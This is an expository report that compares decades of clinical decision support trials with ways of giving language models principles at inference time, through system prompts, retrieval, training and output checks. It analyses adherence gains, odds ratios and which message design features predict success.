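# What clinical decision support research suggests about giving language models principles at inference time

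## What is being compared, and why might medicine have something to teach?

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient during that patient's care. Much of the advice comes from clinical practice guidelines, which are expert groups' written recommendations for care. Hospitals and general practices have tested such systems for about fifty years, often in randomised trials, to learn whether on-screen messages change what clinicians do.

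Developers of large language models now have a similar problem. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Developers can influence its behaviour by giving it a written description of the behaviour they want when it answers. Such a statement is a principle, whether it is a rule, a value or a guideline recommendation. Engineers call the moment of use inference time, to distinguish it from the earlier training that sets the model's internal numbers, or weights. In both settings, people with a general view of good conduct try to influence a particular decision by supplying words shortly before it.

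Research on clinical decision support is worth consulting because it goes back decades and much of it is disappointing. *The GUIDES checklist* (Van de Velde, Kunnamo and colleagues, 2018) describes forty years of research with mixed success and, on average, modest gains in adherence, the share of cases in which clinicians take the recommended action. Researchers have spent those decades finding out why sound advice fails to change behaviour, so they have probably met some of the difficulties that model developers are now meeting for the first time.

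### One message, from guideline to decision

*Beyond the threshold* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple case. A patient has high LDL cholesterol, and a guideline recommends a statin, a drug that lowers it. The aim is to get that recommendation to the doctor during the visit.

Guidelines usually appear as text, which medical experts and software specialists must then translate into rules that a computer can run, as *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* describes. Jones and colleagues complain that guidelines are often "ambiguous and non-committal", which makes them hard to translate. Their example is an asthma guideline of more than 400 pages, whose recommendations depend on lung tests and symptoms that doctors do not routinely record in coded form. A finished rule is much shorter. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable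 clinical decision support services* sets out a format in which each rule has an identifier (such as "Hypertension 1"), a context describing the patient's current state, a purpose (such as drug treatment or lifestyle advice) and a triggering condition.

The rule runs when its trigger occurs, which in the statin case is an office visit. The software then fetches its input data, the latest LDL result, and compares it with a threshold. A better rule also checks whether anyone has prescribed a statin before, so that the doctor isn't advised to start a drug the patient already takes. At Geisinger, an American health provider, a diabetes system uses four input variables to choose among 93 possible messages. Each extra variable makes the advice more specific but, according to Jones and colleagues, exponentially enlarges the database that staff must maintain. Sometimes the record lacks a necessary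 fact. The system can then show an unobtrusive note and save the interrupting message for patients whose data are complete.

If a patient's LDL level is high, a message appears. A message like this one, which proposes recommended care, is a reminder. An alert warns about an action under way, such as an order for two drugs that interact dangerously. The term "clinical message" covers both. The text a doctor sees can be very brief. *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system* describes a Dutch system with 30 rules that showed its recommendations in a floating window, as items of one to three words. By default, the window was collapsed and showed only two letters of each item until the doctor moved the mouse over it. Elderly patients had a median of four recommendations each.

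Finally, the doctor decides how to respond. The statin message may offer options to order the drug, defer the message, schedule another test, or add a diagnosis to the patient's problem list. Researchers call it an override when a clinician dismisses an alert or proceeds against it, and clinicians can do the same with a reminder. An override is appropriate when the message doesn't fit the patient, for example if this patient stopped taking statins last year because of muscle pain and nobody recorded it.

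Most systems in use still work roughly like this, using rules to display alerts. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* notes that the US government requires the electronic record systems it certifies to include evidence-based decision support.

### Where a principle can enter a language model

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) describes the two main phases of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns statistical relationships between words from vast quantities of text, and picks up whatever attitudes that text contains. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on curated examples of helpful answers, adjust it towards answers that people or other models judge better, and reward sound step-by-step reasoning. After that, the model's weights usually stay fixed, but its context still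 varies between conversations. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next words: standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and its own answer so far. Text that a person or program gives to a model is called a prompt.

Suppose a model is given the principle "suggest a human expert where relevant", and a tenant asks it whether she may stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the heating.

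Developers can introduce the principle through training. In Constitutional AI, they write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a second language model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. Training then adjusts the first model's weights to make the preferred answers more likely. After enough comparisons in which the better answer refers somebody to a lawyer or a doctor, the model may refer the tenant to a housing adviser with no such instruction in its context. Williams and colleagues point out that the judging model is only a proxy for the values that matter, and that a further "reward" model imitates the judge, so the model's behaviour towards the tenant is several approximations removed from the principle the developers wrote.

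A developer can also put the sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. This changes no weights, which makes it easy to study. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten open-source models the same medical ethics questions under four conditions: no constitution, the American Medical Association's principles, World Health Organization guidance on AI for health, and a short safety text in the spirit of "first, do no harm". Only the text changed, so any systematic difference between a model's answers had to come from it. With a fixed prompt, the sentence about experts is in the context whether the tenant is asking about her rent or another user wants a limerick.

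Retrieval is more selective, because a program searches a store of texts and adds only those that fit the present case to the context. *Align on the Fly* (2023) built a store of 957,778 rules, nearly all of them from Chinese law and the rest from textbooks, professional codes and everyday social norms. Software converts each rule and each incoming question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model then receives the question along with the rules whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The paper calls this "externalized" alignment, in contrast to the "internalized" kind that training produces.

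The tenant's question might not fetch the principle about experts, because a question about heating and rent has little meaning in common with a sentence about experts. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) reports the same difficulty with formatting rules. An instruction to write "USD" next to amounts of money had no similarity, by this measure, to the questions it applied to.

The remaining possibility is to check the answer after it is drafted. The model writes its answer to the tenant, then the same model or another program tests the draft against the principle and returns it for revision if it mentions no adviser. Developers already run related checks. Williams and colleagues describe classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of deployed models. Some of these classifiers score answers against a written list of permitted and restricted content. They look for forbidden content,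 whereas the tenant's case needs a check for something missing.

At each of these points, somebody or something has to determine what "where relevant" means. A CDSS team must define relevance in coded data before its rule can run. With a language model, the definition may depend on the training examples, on how the model interprets a fixed prompt as it answers, on the search program, or on the checker. Nobody needs to write 93 messages in advance, but there may also be no written account of when the principle applies.

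### The two chains side by side

| In the clinic | In a language model | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Principle | States in general terms what to do |
| Trigger | Retrieval | Selects the advice for this case |
| Message on the screen | Text in the context | Puts the advice before the decision-maker |
| Override | Non-compliance | The decision departs from the advice |
| Medical education | Training | Shapes behaviour before the case arises |

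The timing also matches fairly well. A reminder that appears as the visit begins is like a principle retrieved before the model answers, while an alert on a prescription the doctor has just entered is closer to a check on a draft. The fixed system prompt fits worst. Its medical equivalent would be a record system that opened every patient's file with the same page of guidelines, whatever the reason for the visit. NHS England's *Supporting clinical decisions with health information technology* lists five things for designers to get right (the information, the person who receives it, the format, the channel and the timing), and such a page would appear at the wrong time for most patients.

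The term "non-compliance" needs the same care as "override". A model that writes the limerick without recommending a poet has done nothing wrong, but a study that counts every departure from a principle as a failure will count this as one.

The main reason to expect the two fields to share a problem is in the bottom row of the table. Decision support developed partly because teaching doctors was not enough. Jones and colleagues judge that continuing education, which takes place away from practice, has limited impact at best on the quality of care. They also judge that even a doctor who kept up with the literature would struggle to apply it at the point of care without some aid. Language models show a comparable gap between knowing guidance and applying it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested eight leading models on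 clinical guidelines. The models detected the relevant guideline in 71.1% to 89.6% of cases, but in conversations of several turns they adhered to it in only 21.8% to 63.2%. For recommendations critical to safety, detection was higher and adherence lower. An automated pipeline produced these figures, so they contain some noise, and newer models may do better. Still, the gap is large, and more knowledge alone would not obviously close it.

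### How the studies keep score

Medical trials distinguish process measures from outcome measures. A process measure records whether clinicians took the recommended action, such as prescribing a statin. An outcome measure records how the patient fared, such as a lower cholesterol level or, better, no heart attack. A system can improve what clinicians do without improving how patients fare. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings* (Heselmans, Van de Velde and colleagues, 2009) reviewed systems that guided doctors through multi-step guidelines, and called a system successful if at least half of the measured results improved significantly. Compared with usual care, seven of the seventeen studies with process measures met that standard, but no study met it for patient outcomes. For the tenant, the process measure is whether the answer mentions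 a housing adviser, and the outcome measure is whether she ends up better off. Studies of language models mostly report process measures.

Changes in adherence are measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If a reminder raises adherence from 40% to 46%, the gain is 6 percentage points, or a 15% relative increase. Baseline adherence is adherence without the message, which is 40% in this example.

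Many trials report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 90% chance has odds of 9. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Weiner (2022), reporting on research into decision support, found that care plans that took account of a patient's circumstances were more likely to improve the problem that had first raised concern, with an odds ratio of 2.1 and a range of uncertainty from 1.4 to 3.3. That does not mean 2.1 times as many patients improved. The size of the change depends on how many patients improve under ordinary plans. If half do, an odds ratio of 2.1 corresponds to 68% improving under plans that take account of circumstances, and if 90% do, it corresponds to 95%.

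Positive predictive value is the share of messages shown that apply to the case. If a system shows ten reminders and four fit their patients, the value is 40%. Search engineers call this precision. When a search adds principles to a language model's context, precision is the share of those principles that bear on the question.

### An argument by analogy

The comparison is an argument by analogy. Giving a language model principles at inference time resembles giving a clinician decision support in some respects, so a finding about one is a reason to expect something similar in the other. That reason is only as strong as the resemblance, and models, unlike clinicians, don't work shifts or have patients waiting. Medical trials can suggest what to measure in a language model and which failures to look for, but we cannot use them to estimate how many percentage points a principle in a prompt would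 add to a model's performance.

No publication appears to compare the CDSS trials with the evidence on principles given to models at inference time. Research that combines the two subjects is rare, and it usually has the language model giving advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a language model tool in Kenya that checks clinicians' work at key decision points, and found that clinicians who had it made fewer clinical errors. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by translating guidelines into a form that a language model can execute, but its purpose is also to support clinicians.

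Two works from 2026 draw related analogies. Williams and colleagues compare the professional codes, training and supervision of therapists with the stated values, training and oversight of models. However, supervision reviews practice over time, and their scheme does not cover advice that arrives during a decision. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models, including the now superseded Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to open files one at a time. Under default conditions, none of them did. Shin compares this with audits of surgical checklists, which have found a gap of 96.5 percentage points between what people said they did and what they did. This comparison is close to the subject of this report, but it concerns procedures that people claim to have followed, whereas a CDSS message is meant to change what they do next.

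The most similar engineered system is one that Vahdat and Vaezipoor built for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It turns users' past corrections into short rules. For each rule, a language model identifies when in the earlier session the rule would have prevented the mistake, and the system adds the rule to the context when an agent reaches a similar point again. Agents complied in 95% of cases, against 55% when the system retrieved excerpts from old sessions instead. The same team built both the system and the test, and several features changed at once, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the timing of the rules. A CDSS designer would recognise the system's design, but none of the 29 works the paper cites is about clinical decision support.

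## How much do computer messages change what clinicians do?

Research on this question goes back to a small trial in the 1970s whose results were much better than most that followed. In *Protocol-based computer reminders*, McDonald (1976) tested reminders in an outpatient internal medicine clinic. He took 390 rules from the medical literature and ran them on patients' computer records. The rules suggested asking about a symptom, examining a physical sign, ordering a test or changing treatment. If a patient took a diuretic, for example, the computer suggested checking blood potassium. It printed the reminders for doctors to read at the visit.

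One group of residents (doctors in specialist training) received the reminders for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. Tang's 1999 commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, reports that doctors acted on the suggestions about twice as often when they had the reminders. This held at every level of training and for all three kinds of suggestion. McDonald concluded that doctors were overlooking things they already meant to do, because of human frailty rather than ignorance or greed. Tang thinks the doctors accepted the computer so easily because its rules reflected their own intentions.

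Two later experiments support McDonald's explanation. McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980), in *Physician response to computer reminders*, added references to the medical literature to some of the messages. The references made no significant difference, though they might have helped if doctors had been failing for lack of knowledge. They also did not lead doctors to read the cited articles, although the researchers kept copies nearby. In a two-year trial that McDonald and a larger team published in 1984, residents with reminders took 49% of the recommended actions, compared with 29% for residents without them. The doctors' intentions predicted their actions only in the group that received reminders. Without reminders, a doctor's good opinion of flu vaccination did not predict whether patients got the vaccine.

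The evidence comes from trainees using a system the researchers built, and even in the group that received reminders, intentions explained only a third of the variation in response. Still, the idea matters for language models, which also detect relevant guidelines more often than they follow them. If lapses of attention are the problem, a well-timed sentence could help even if it tells the decision-maker nothing new.

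### The average across 122 trials

A gain of 20 percentage points was unusual. *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* cites an earlier review of 32 comparisons of on-screen reminders, in which the median gain in adherence was 4.2 points. Some of the same researchers later reviewed many more trials. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) looked for controlled trials published up to August 2019. They included only trials that compared usual care with on-screen advice that reached clinicians, mostly doctors, inside their normal record system while they were caring for the patient.

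A meta-analysis of 122 trials, covering 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians, found that computerised decision support systems raised the share of patients receiving the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). Prescribing improved least, by 4.4 points, and record-keeping most, by 7.1, with vaccination and test ordering in between. Many trials measured several things at once, and a "best case" analysis using only the largest improvement from each trial gave an average of 8.5 points. Trials from 2009 onwards showed no larger improvements than earlier ones, even though record systems had changed a great deal.

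The gains varied widely around the average. Even if every system had the same effect, the trials would report different gains, because chance affects which doctors and patients end up in each group. Kwan and colleagues used a statistic called I² to estimate the share of the variation that goes beyond what chance would produce. It was 76%, so about three quarters of the variation probably reflects real differences between the trials, whether in the software, the clinics, the tasks or the research methods.

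The range shows how many points apart the results were, which I² doesn't because it is a proportion. In the most successful quarter of trials, adherence rose by between 10 and 62 points. The confidence interval of 4.0 to 7.6 describes only the uncertainty about the average, so a hospital that installs a new system could easily get a result outside that interval.

Kwan and colleagues looked for what the successful trials had in common by comparing their design features, which the next section covers, and study characteristics. In their final model, two study characteristics predicted larger gains. Trials in children's medicine gained 13.6 points more than others, although there were only nine of them, and trials with low baseline adherence gained 3.2 points more. Accounting for both left the unexplained variation essentially unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that averaging results that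 differ this much is generally inadvisable. They did so partly to show how little guidance such a large body of trials gives about when these systems work. Although their average summarizes past trials well, it is therefore a poor predictor of how much any particular system will help.

### What a gain of six points amounts to

In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care. When clinicians have the system, this rises by 5.8 points to about 45%, so about 55 of every 100 patients still go without it. Even the best-case increase of 8.5 points would leave more than half without the recommended care.

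The same trials give a pooled odds ratio of 1.43. At a baseline adherence of 39.4%, the odds are 0.65, and multiplying them by 1.43 gives 0.93, or a probability of 48%. At a baseline of 90%, the same calculation gives 93%. The table also includes the baselines that mark the lowest and highest quarters of the trials.

| Baseline adherence | Adherence after applying an odds ratio of 1.43 | Gain in percentage points |
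|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 23.0% | 5.7 |
| 39.4% | 48.2% | 8.8 |
| 62.3% | 70.3% | 8.0 |
| 90.0% | 92.8% | 2.8 |

The gain at 39.4% is larger than 5.8 points because the researchers averaged the odds ratios and the percentage-point gains separately, and the two averages need not agree. The last row matters more because it shows that when adherence is already high, the same effect on the odds produces a much smaller absolute gain, since few patients are left to reach. The same limit applies to language models. If a model already follows a principle in 90% of cases, stating the principle in its context can add at most 10 points.

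This arithmetic does not fully explain why trials with low baselines had larger gains. Kwan and colleagues found larger gains below the median baseline than above it, but a constant odds ratio would produce a smaller gain at a baseline of 17.3% than at 62.3%. If the difference they found is real (its confidence interval runs from 0 to 6.4 points), messages have a stronger relative effect where adherence is poor. One plausible reason is that when most patients go without a drug, more of the omissions are likely to be lapses that a reminder can correct. If nine patients in ten already take it, many of the others may have a good reason not to.

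In *How effective are clinical decision support systems?*, an editorial published alongside the review, Sarkar and Samal (2020) praise its use of absolute differences because these show plainly that the benefit is modest. A gain of six percentage points can still be worthwhile for actions such as vaccination and cancer screening, which Kwan's team give as examples, because a small increase across a whole population prevents a good deal of illness. Where the recommended action has a weaker link to health, they doubt that the gain justifies another source of frustration for clinicians.

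### Messages that nobody opened

Some systems have no effect. *Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines on management of asthma and angina* (Eccles, McColl and colleagues, 2002) describes one such case, a trial in 60 general practices in north-east England whose doctors already used computers extensively during consultations. Half received a computerised guideline for asthma and half received one for angina. Each group served as the control for the other's condition, so both had new software and the attention of a research team. The researchers examined records from the year before and the year after the software arrived, and the staff who extracted data by hand didn't know which guideline a practice had received.

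The software suggested treatment for the particular patient, using information from the record. It had no significant effect on how often patients saw a doctor, on any aspect of their care, on prescribing or on how patients said they felt. Every clinician in the study had also received a paper summary of both guidelines, so the trial measured what the software added to the paper summary. The researchers designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, such as a rise from 45% to 55%, so they could have missed a gain as small as the one Kwan's team later found to be typical.

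The usage log makes a hidden benefit less likely. It recorded each time a clinician went beyond the guideline's first screen, and for much of the study the median was zero. Eccles and colleagues think this low use almost certainly explains the null result, and they describe several obstacles. The guideline ran separately from the rest of the record. Clinicians could not reach parts of the record while the guideline was open, and if they left it, they had to start again from the beginning. Only two people from each practice were invited to the training day. Patients with asthma might also have come about arthritis or depression and not wanted to discuss their asthma. At first the guideline opened automatically with the record of any eligible patient. After four months of feedback from the practices, the team changed it to appear only when a clinician entered a relevant diagnostic code.

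Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed trials in which clinicians were free to use or ignore the system. They defined uptake as the number of times clinicians used the system divided by the number of times they could have used it. Across 55 studies, average uptake was 34.2%, with a confidence interval of 23.2% to 47.1%. Some studies counted responses to individual messages, some counted patients, and others counted clinicians who had used the system at least once. Heterogeneity between studies was very high (I² = 99.9%), so the average is a poor guide to uptake of any one system.

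Of the 443 eligible studies, 388 did not report uptake. When one of these studies finds no benefit, readers can't tell whether clinicians rejected the advice or never saw it. Suppose clinicians used the advice in 34.2% of cases and unused advice had no effect. An average gain of 5.8 points would then mean a gain of about 17 points in the cases where they used it. This rough calculation suggests that low use could hide a substantial effect, but it is not an estimate of the true effect, because the two reviews cover different trials and clinicians may be more likely to open advice they are already inclined to follow.

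Displaying the advice automatically does not guarantee an effect either. Förberg, Unbeck and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of computer reminders on complications of peripheral venous catheters*, ran a trial on 12 wards of a Swedish children's hospital. On half the wards, reminders about hygiene and daily inspection appeared as speech bubbles whenever a nurse moved the cursor over the form for recording a catheter. The complication rate rose from 40.6% to 41.9% on the wards with reminders and from 40.3% to 46.9% on the others. The difference favoured the reminders but was not statistically significant, and nurses' own reports of following the guideline did not improve significantly.

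A language model processes all the text in its context, so one cause of failure in the clinic, the unopened window, doesn't apply to it. The Swedish trial is a closer comparison to language models because the text did appear there, and behaviour still changed little, if at all.

### Why better care seldom shows up in patients' health

Thirty of the trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed also reported whether patients reached clinical endpoints, such as a target blood pressure, readmission to hospital or death. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from a worsening of 0.7 points to an improvement of 1.9. In trials that reported average blood pressure, the lower (diastolic) reading fell by a median of 1 mm Hg and the upper (systolic) reading rose by the same amount. Heselmans and colleagues found the same pattern in guideline systems a decade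 earlier.

Part of the explanation is that the effect shrinks at each step between a message and a patient's health. A reminder may persuade a doctor to prescribe a statin for six more patients in every 100, but some of the six won't take it, and most of those who do would not have had a heart attack in the next few years anyway. The effect can shrink even more for safety alerts. *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of medication errors injure a patient. At that rate, a system that halved errors from ten per 100 patients to five would prevent about one injury for every 2,000 patients. The median trial in Kwan's review had 2,237 patients, only some of whom had clinicians who received the messages, so a trial of that size would probably be too small to detect the benefit.

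Rare events cannot be the whole explanation, though. Many patients miss their blood pressure target, so a trial has plenty of room to show improvement, yet the typical gain was close to zero. The recommended action may have been too weak. Measuring blood pressure more often or recording a plan to treat it improves a process measure but doesn't lower blood pressure.

Relatively few trials are designed to show whether guideline-based decision support improves patients' health. In *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 review protocol, Aksu, Gashi and colleagues describe a search for randomised trials that measured patients' health directly and explained how the software applied a guideline. They started with 6,203 records and kept 18 papers. They consider the existing evidence on patient outcomes inconclusive.

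### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent estimate comes from Tsang and colleagues, who combined 74 randomised trials of digital safety tools in primary care. They found odds ratios of 1.46 for safe prescribing and 1.77 for other process measures, such as timely laboratory tests. NIHR PSRC: Greater Manchester's *Digital tools in GP practices can help reduce patient harm, study finds* (2026), a news item from the research collaboration that funded the work, describes the first figure as a 46% improvement in medication safety. This is misleading, because with a baseline of 39.4%, an odds ratio of 1.46 would mean a gain of about nine percentage points.

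Most of these tools did more than show messages. Many also sent clinicians reports on their past performance (audit and feedback), and some contacted patients directly. The odds ratio for safe prescribing was 1.21 for decision support without audit and feedback and 1.75 for the two combined. At the same baseline, an odds ratio of 1.21 means an increase of 4.6 percentage points, almost exactly what Kwan's team found for prescribing.

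For other process measures, decision support without audit and feedback did much better, with an odds ratio of 1.70, or about 13 percentage points at that baseline. This figure may be too high, because Tsang and colleagues found signs that small trials reported larger effects, which can happen when small trials that fail go unpublished. When they kept only trials with a low risk of bias, the odds ratio for all digital tools on these measures fell from 1.77 to 1.40.

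Other recent results fall above and below Kwan's average. *Digital tracking, provider decision support systems, and targeted client communication* (2025), a Cochrane review, covers health workers who used mobile devices to track their patients. With decision support added, the share of mothers visited at home in the week after delivery rose by 10 points, and counselling about infant feeding rose by 12, but the reviewers have low certainty in both results. In one trial that also sent messages to patients, adherence improved for anaemia, diabetes and high blood pressure in pregnancy but probably fell for abnormal foetal growth.

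Kwan and colleagues seem to have been too pessimistic about decision support for hospital antibiotics. They used a pop-up about the overuse of broad-spectrum drugs to illustrate a message likely to fail, arguing that a doctor with a very sick patient is thinking about that patient's survival and will probably ignore it. But Hatton, Quarton and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing*, found high-quality evidence linking decision support to less broad-spectrum prescribing. The evidence that it improved adherence to prescribing guidelines was weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.75 from mostly non-randomised studies.

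These reviews give little reason to change the estimate for messages used alone. When baseline adherence is near 40%, it is still reasonable to expect an improvement of about five percentage points in prescribing. For tests and other tasks, the improvement may be somewhat larger than Kwan's team found, and programmes that add feedback or contact with patients can produce larger improvements still.

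The newer evidence on patients' health is slightly more encouraging. Tsang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.17 (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30) for avoiding adverse events such as unplanned hospital admissions. If 95% of patients would have avoided such an event anyway, this raises the share to 95.7%. That gain is well within the range Kwan's team found for clinical endpoints. In the antibiotic studies, fewer patients died after hospitals introduced the software, but the confidence interval is consistent with no effect, and most of the studies compared one period with another without randomisation.

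The clearest benefit to patients is in preventing falls. *Effectiveness of clinical decision support in fall prevention among older adults* (2026) reports that decision support probably reduces the rate of falls by about a quarter in hospitals and residential care. Among older people living at home, the reduction was only about 3%. Four in ten of the tools were not electronic, so the result is better evidence for giving staff structured advice about a patient than for delivering that advice by computer.

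## Which features make a clinical message work?

Some systems change nothing, while a few raise adherence by tens of percentage points, so designers want to know what the successful ones have in common. The standard answer comes from Kawamoto, Houlihan, Balas and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*. They reviewed 70 randomised trials covering about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients, and recorded which systems had each of 15 features that earlier writers had repeatedly recommended.

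### Four features and five rights

Four of the 15 features predicted success independently of the rest:

- The advice reaches clinicians automatically as part of their normal work, so they don't have to go looking for it.
- It recommends an action. "Start a beta blocker" is a recommendation, whereas "high risk of coronary artery disease" is only an assessment.
- It arrives when and where the clinician is deciding.
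- A computer generates it. Some of the older systems relied on staff who searched patients' charts by hand.

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 significantly improved practice. Kawamoto and colleagues thought the features all worked by making it easier for clinicians to get advice and act on it.

Designers commonly use the five items on NHS England's list (information, person, format, channel and timing) as a rule of thumb, which they call the five rights. The rule is useful for planning but hard to test, because it doesn't define "right" in advance. If a message fails, its designers can always conclude that the format or the timing was wrong.

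### How counting successes produced the list

Kawamoto and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the system produced a statistically and clinically significant improvement. They then compared the success rates of systems with and without each feature. Systems that automatically delivered advice succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 0% for systems that clinicians had to seek out. Systems that made recommendations had a success rate 35 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 8 to 58) than systems that gave only assessments. The researchers also used logistic regression to estimate how each feature was related to the odds of success when the others were held constant.

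This method ignores the size of each gain. Suppose two simple trials both find that a reminder raises adherence from 40% to 46%. The system counts as a success in a trial with 1,000 patients per group, where the difference is statistically significant, but as a failure in a trial with 300 per group, where it isn't. A feature that happens to be common in large trials can therefore look effective when it isn't.

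The review also had few failures to learn from. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) point out in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* that the review tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, only 23 of which were failures. A common statistical standard is ten failures per feature, which would have required about 460 studies. The result for automatic delivery depends on even fewer cases. If all 48 successes were automatic systems, and automatic systems succeeded 75% of the time, there were 64 automatic systems and only seven that clinicians had to consult for themselves.

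### Two larger comparisons

Roshanov and colleagues repeated the exercise with 162 randomised trials. They limited their main analysis to six features chosen in advance. They counted a system as effective if it significantly improved the trial's main outcome, or at least half of the outcomes if there were several. By this standard, 94 of the 162 were effective.

Kwan and colleagues compared the average gain in adherence between trials with a feature and trials without it, rather than sorting trials into successes and failures. The table shows both sets of results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds ratios here concern a system's chance of succeeding in its trial, not a patient's chance of receiving the recommended care.

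| Feature | Odds ratio for success (Roshanov and colleagues) | Difference in gain, percentage points (Kwan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician must give a reason for declining | 11.23 (1.98 to 63.72) | +4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |
| Clinician can carry out the action from the message | 0.77 (0.31 to 1.93) | +4.4 (0.9 to 7.9) |
| Message interrupts other work | not tested | +3.2 (−0.4 to 6.7) |
| Advice appears without being requested | 1.48 (0.62 to 3.52) | +2.4 (−3.5 to 8.2) |
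| Designers considered alert fatigue | not tested | +1.7 (−3.5 to 6.8) |
| Designers consulted users | 1.11 (0.49 to 2.48) | +0.1 (−7.3 to 7.5) |
| Message recommends care | not tested | 0.0 (−4.4 to 4.5) |
| Message is likely to be unrelated to the task in hand | not tested | −1.3 (−5.4 to 2.7) |
| Researchers tested their own system | 4.35 (1.66 to 11.44) | −1.5 (−5.1 to 2.0) |
| Message contains patient-specific information | not tested | −4.4 (−9.8 to 1.0) |
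| Advice also goes to the patient | 2.77 (1.07 to 7.17) | not tested |
| Advice arrives at the time of care | 0.61 (0.21 to 1.77) | present in every trial |
| Advice appears inside the record or ordering system | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.80) | present in every trial |

The two reviews define some features slightly differently, and the odds ratios for carrying out the action and for consulting users are not adjusted for other features.

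These comparisons give little support to Kawamoto's list. Neither analysis found a clear association between automatic delivery and better results. Roshanov's team found none for advice given at the time of care, and in Kwan's trials messages that recommended care did no better than messages that didn't. Kawamoto's team found that systems built into charting or ordering software succeeded more often, by 37 percentage points, whereas Roshanov's team found that they succeeded less often. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that clinicians see so many messages inside the record system that they start to ignore them all.

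Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding a message has the most consistent support. It was associated with success in Roshanov's and Kwan's analyses and in Kawamoto's simple comparison, though Kawamoto's association disappeared after adjustment for other features. Letting clinicians act directly from the message, for example by ordering a test with one click, looks useful in Kwan's data but not in Roshanov's. Kwan's team also found gains 4.0 points larger (0.1 to 7.9) when a message encouraged care that patients were missing than when it discouraged unnecessary care.

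Most designers would consider some of the unsupported features important. Kwan and colleagues call a message an "ambush" if it is likely to appear when it has nothing to do with the clinician's current task, such as a vaccination pop-up every time anyone opens the patient's record. Trials of these messages had results similar to the rest, but the intervals are too wide to show that relevance or timing is unimportant. For example, showing a message without requiring a click could add eight points, which is more than the average effect of a whole system, or could reduce the gain by more than three. Only 17 trials considered alert fatigue, and only seven systems were developed in consultation with users.

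None of the design features remained in the final model in Kwan's review. NHS Scotland's *Annex 2*, part of a guide to implementing decision support, calls the review the best current evidence about when such systems work. Kwan and colleagues conclude that achieving a worthwhile improvement still largely takes trial and error.

### Why comparisons across trials are weak evidence

Most of these trials randomly assigned clinicians or patients to have a system or go without it, and none randomly assigned the system's features. A hospital whose alerts prompt clinicians for a reason may also have better software staff, more supportive managers or an easier task. If so, a comparison across trials can make the feature look responsible for an effect that has another cause, a problem known as confounding.

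Kwan's nine trials in children's medicine, with their extra 13.6 points, show how large the error could be. If six of the nine were among the 20 trials that required a reason, they would raise the average gain of those 20 by about 4 points, while the other three would raise the average of the remaining 102 by only 0.4. Requiring a reason would then seem to add 3.7 points even if it had no effect. The real distribution may be different, but an error of this size would account for most of the 4.8 points in the table.

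Trials from the same hospital create a similar problem. According to Roshanov and colleagues, one record system in Indianapolis contributed 16 of their 162 trials, starting with McDonald's 1976 experiment. Anything unusual about that hospital therefore affects many of the results.

The estimates are fragile because they rest on few trials. Roshanov's percentages imply that only 22 of the 162 trials tested a system that required a reason, and that two of the 22 failed. The unadjusted odds ratio was 8.9, but it would have been 4.0 if two more of those trials had failed. Later writers often repeat the finding without mentioning its uncertainty. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), for instance, lists required justification among the features of more successful systems.

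Testing many features adds to the risk of false findings. Kwan's team examined 18 design features one at a time, so about one would probably have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, even if none mattered. Mollon, Chong and colleagues (2009) set out to study 28 features but found only 41 suitable trials (*Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing*).

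Published reports often give too little detail to show what a system was like. Van de Velde and colleagues asked six researchers to assess a sample of 30 trial reports using the GUIDES checklist, and the six agreed that half of the reports gave too little information to judge the system. Roshanov's team asked the original researchers to check its descriptions, but got answers for only 57% of the trials.

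Two of the four people who wrote the 2005 review later published warnings about this kind of evidence. Lobach wrote in a 2013 editorial, *The road to effective clinical decision support*, that evidence on what makes decision support effective was "sorely lacking". Kawamoto co-wrote *The perils of meta-regression to identify clinical decision support system success factors* (2015), which warns that correlating features with results across trials can be misleading. It calls for head-to-head trials, in which one group gets a system with the feature and another gets the same system without it.

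### Changing one feature at a time

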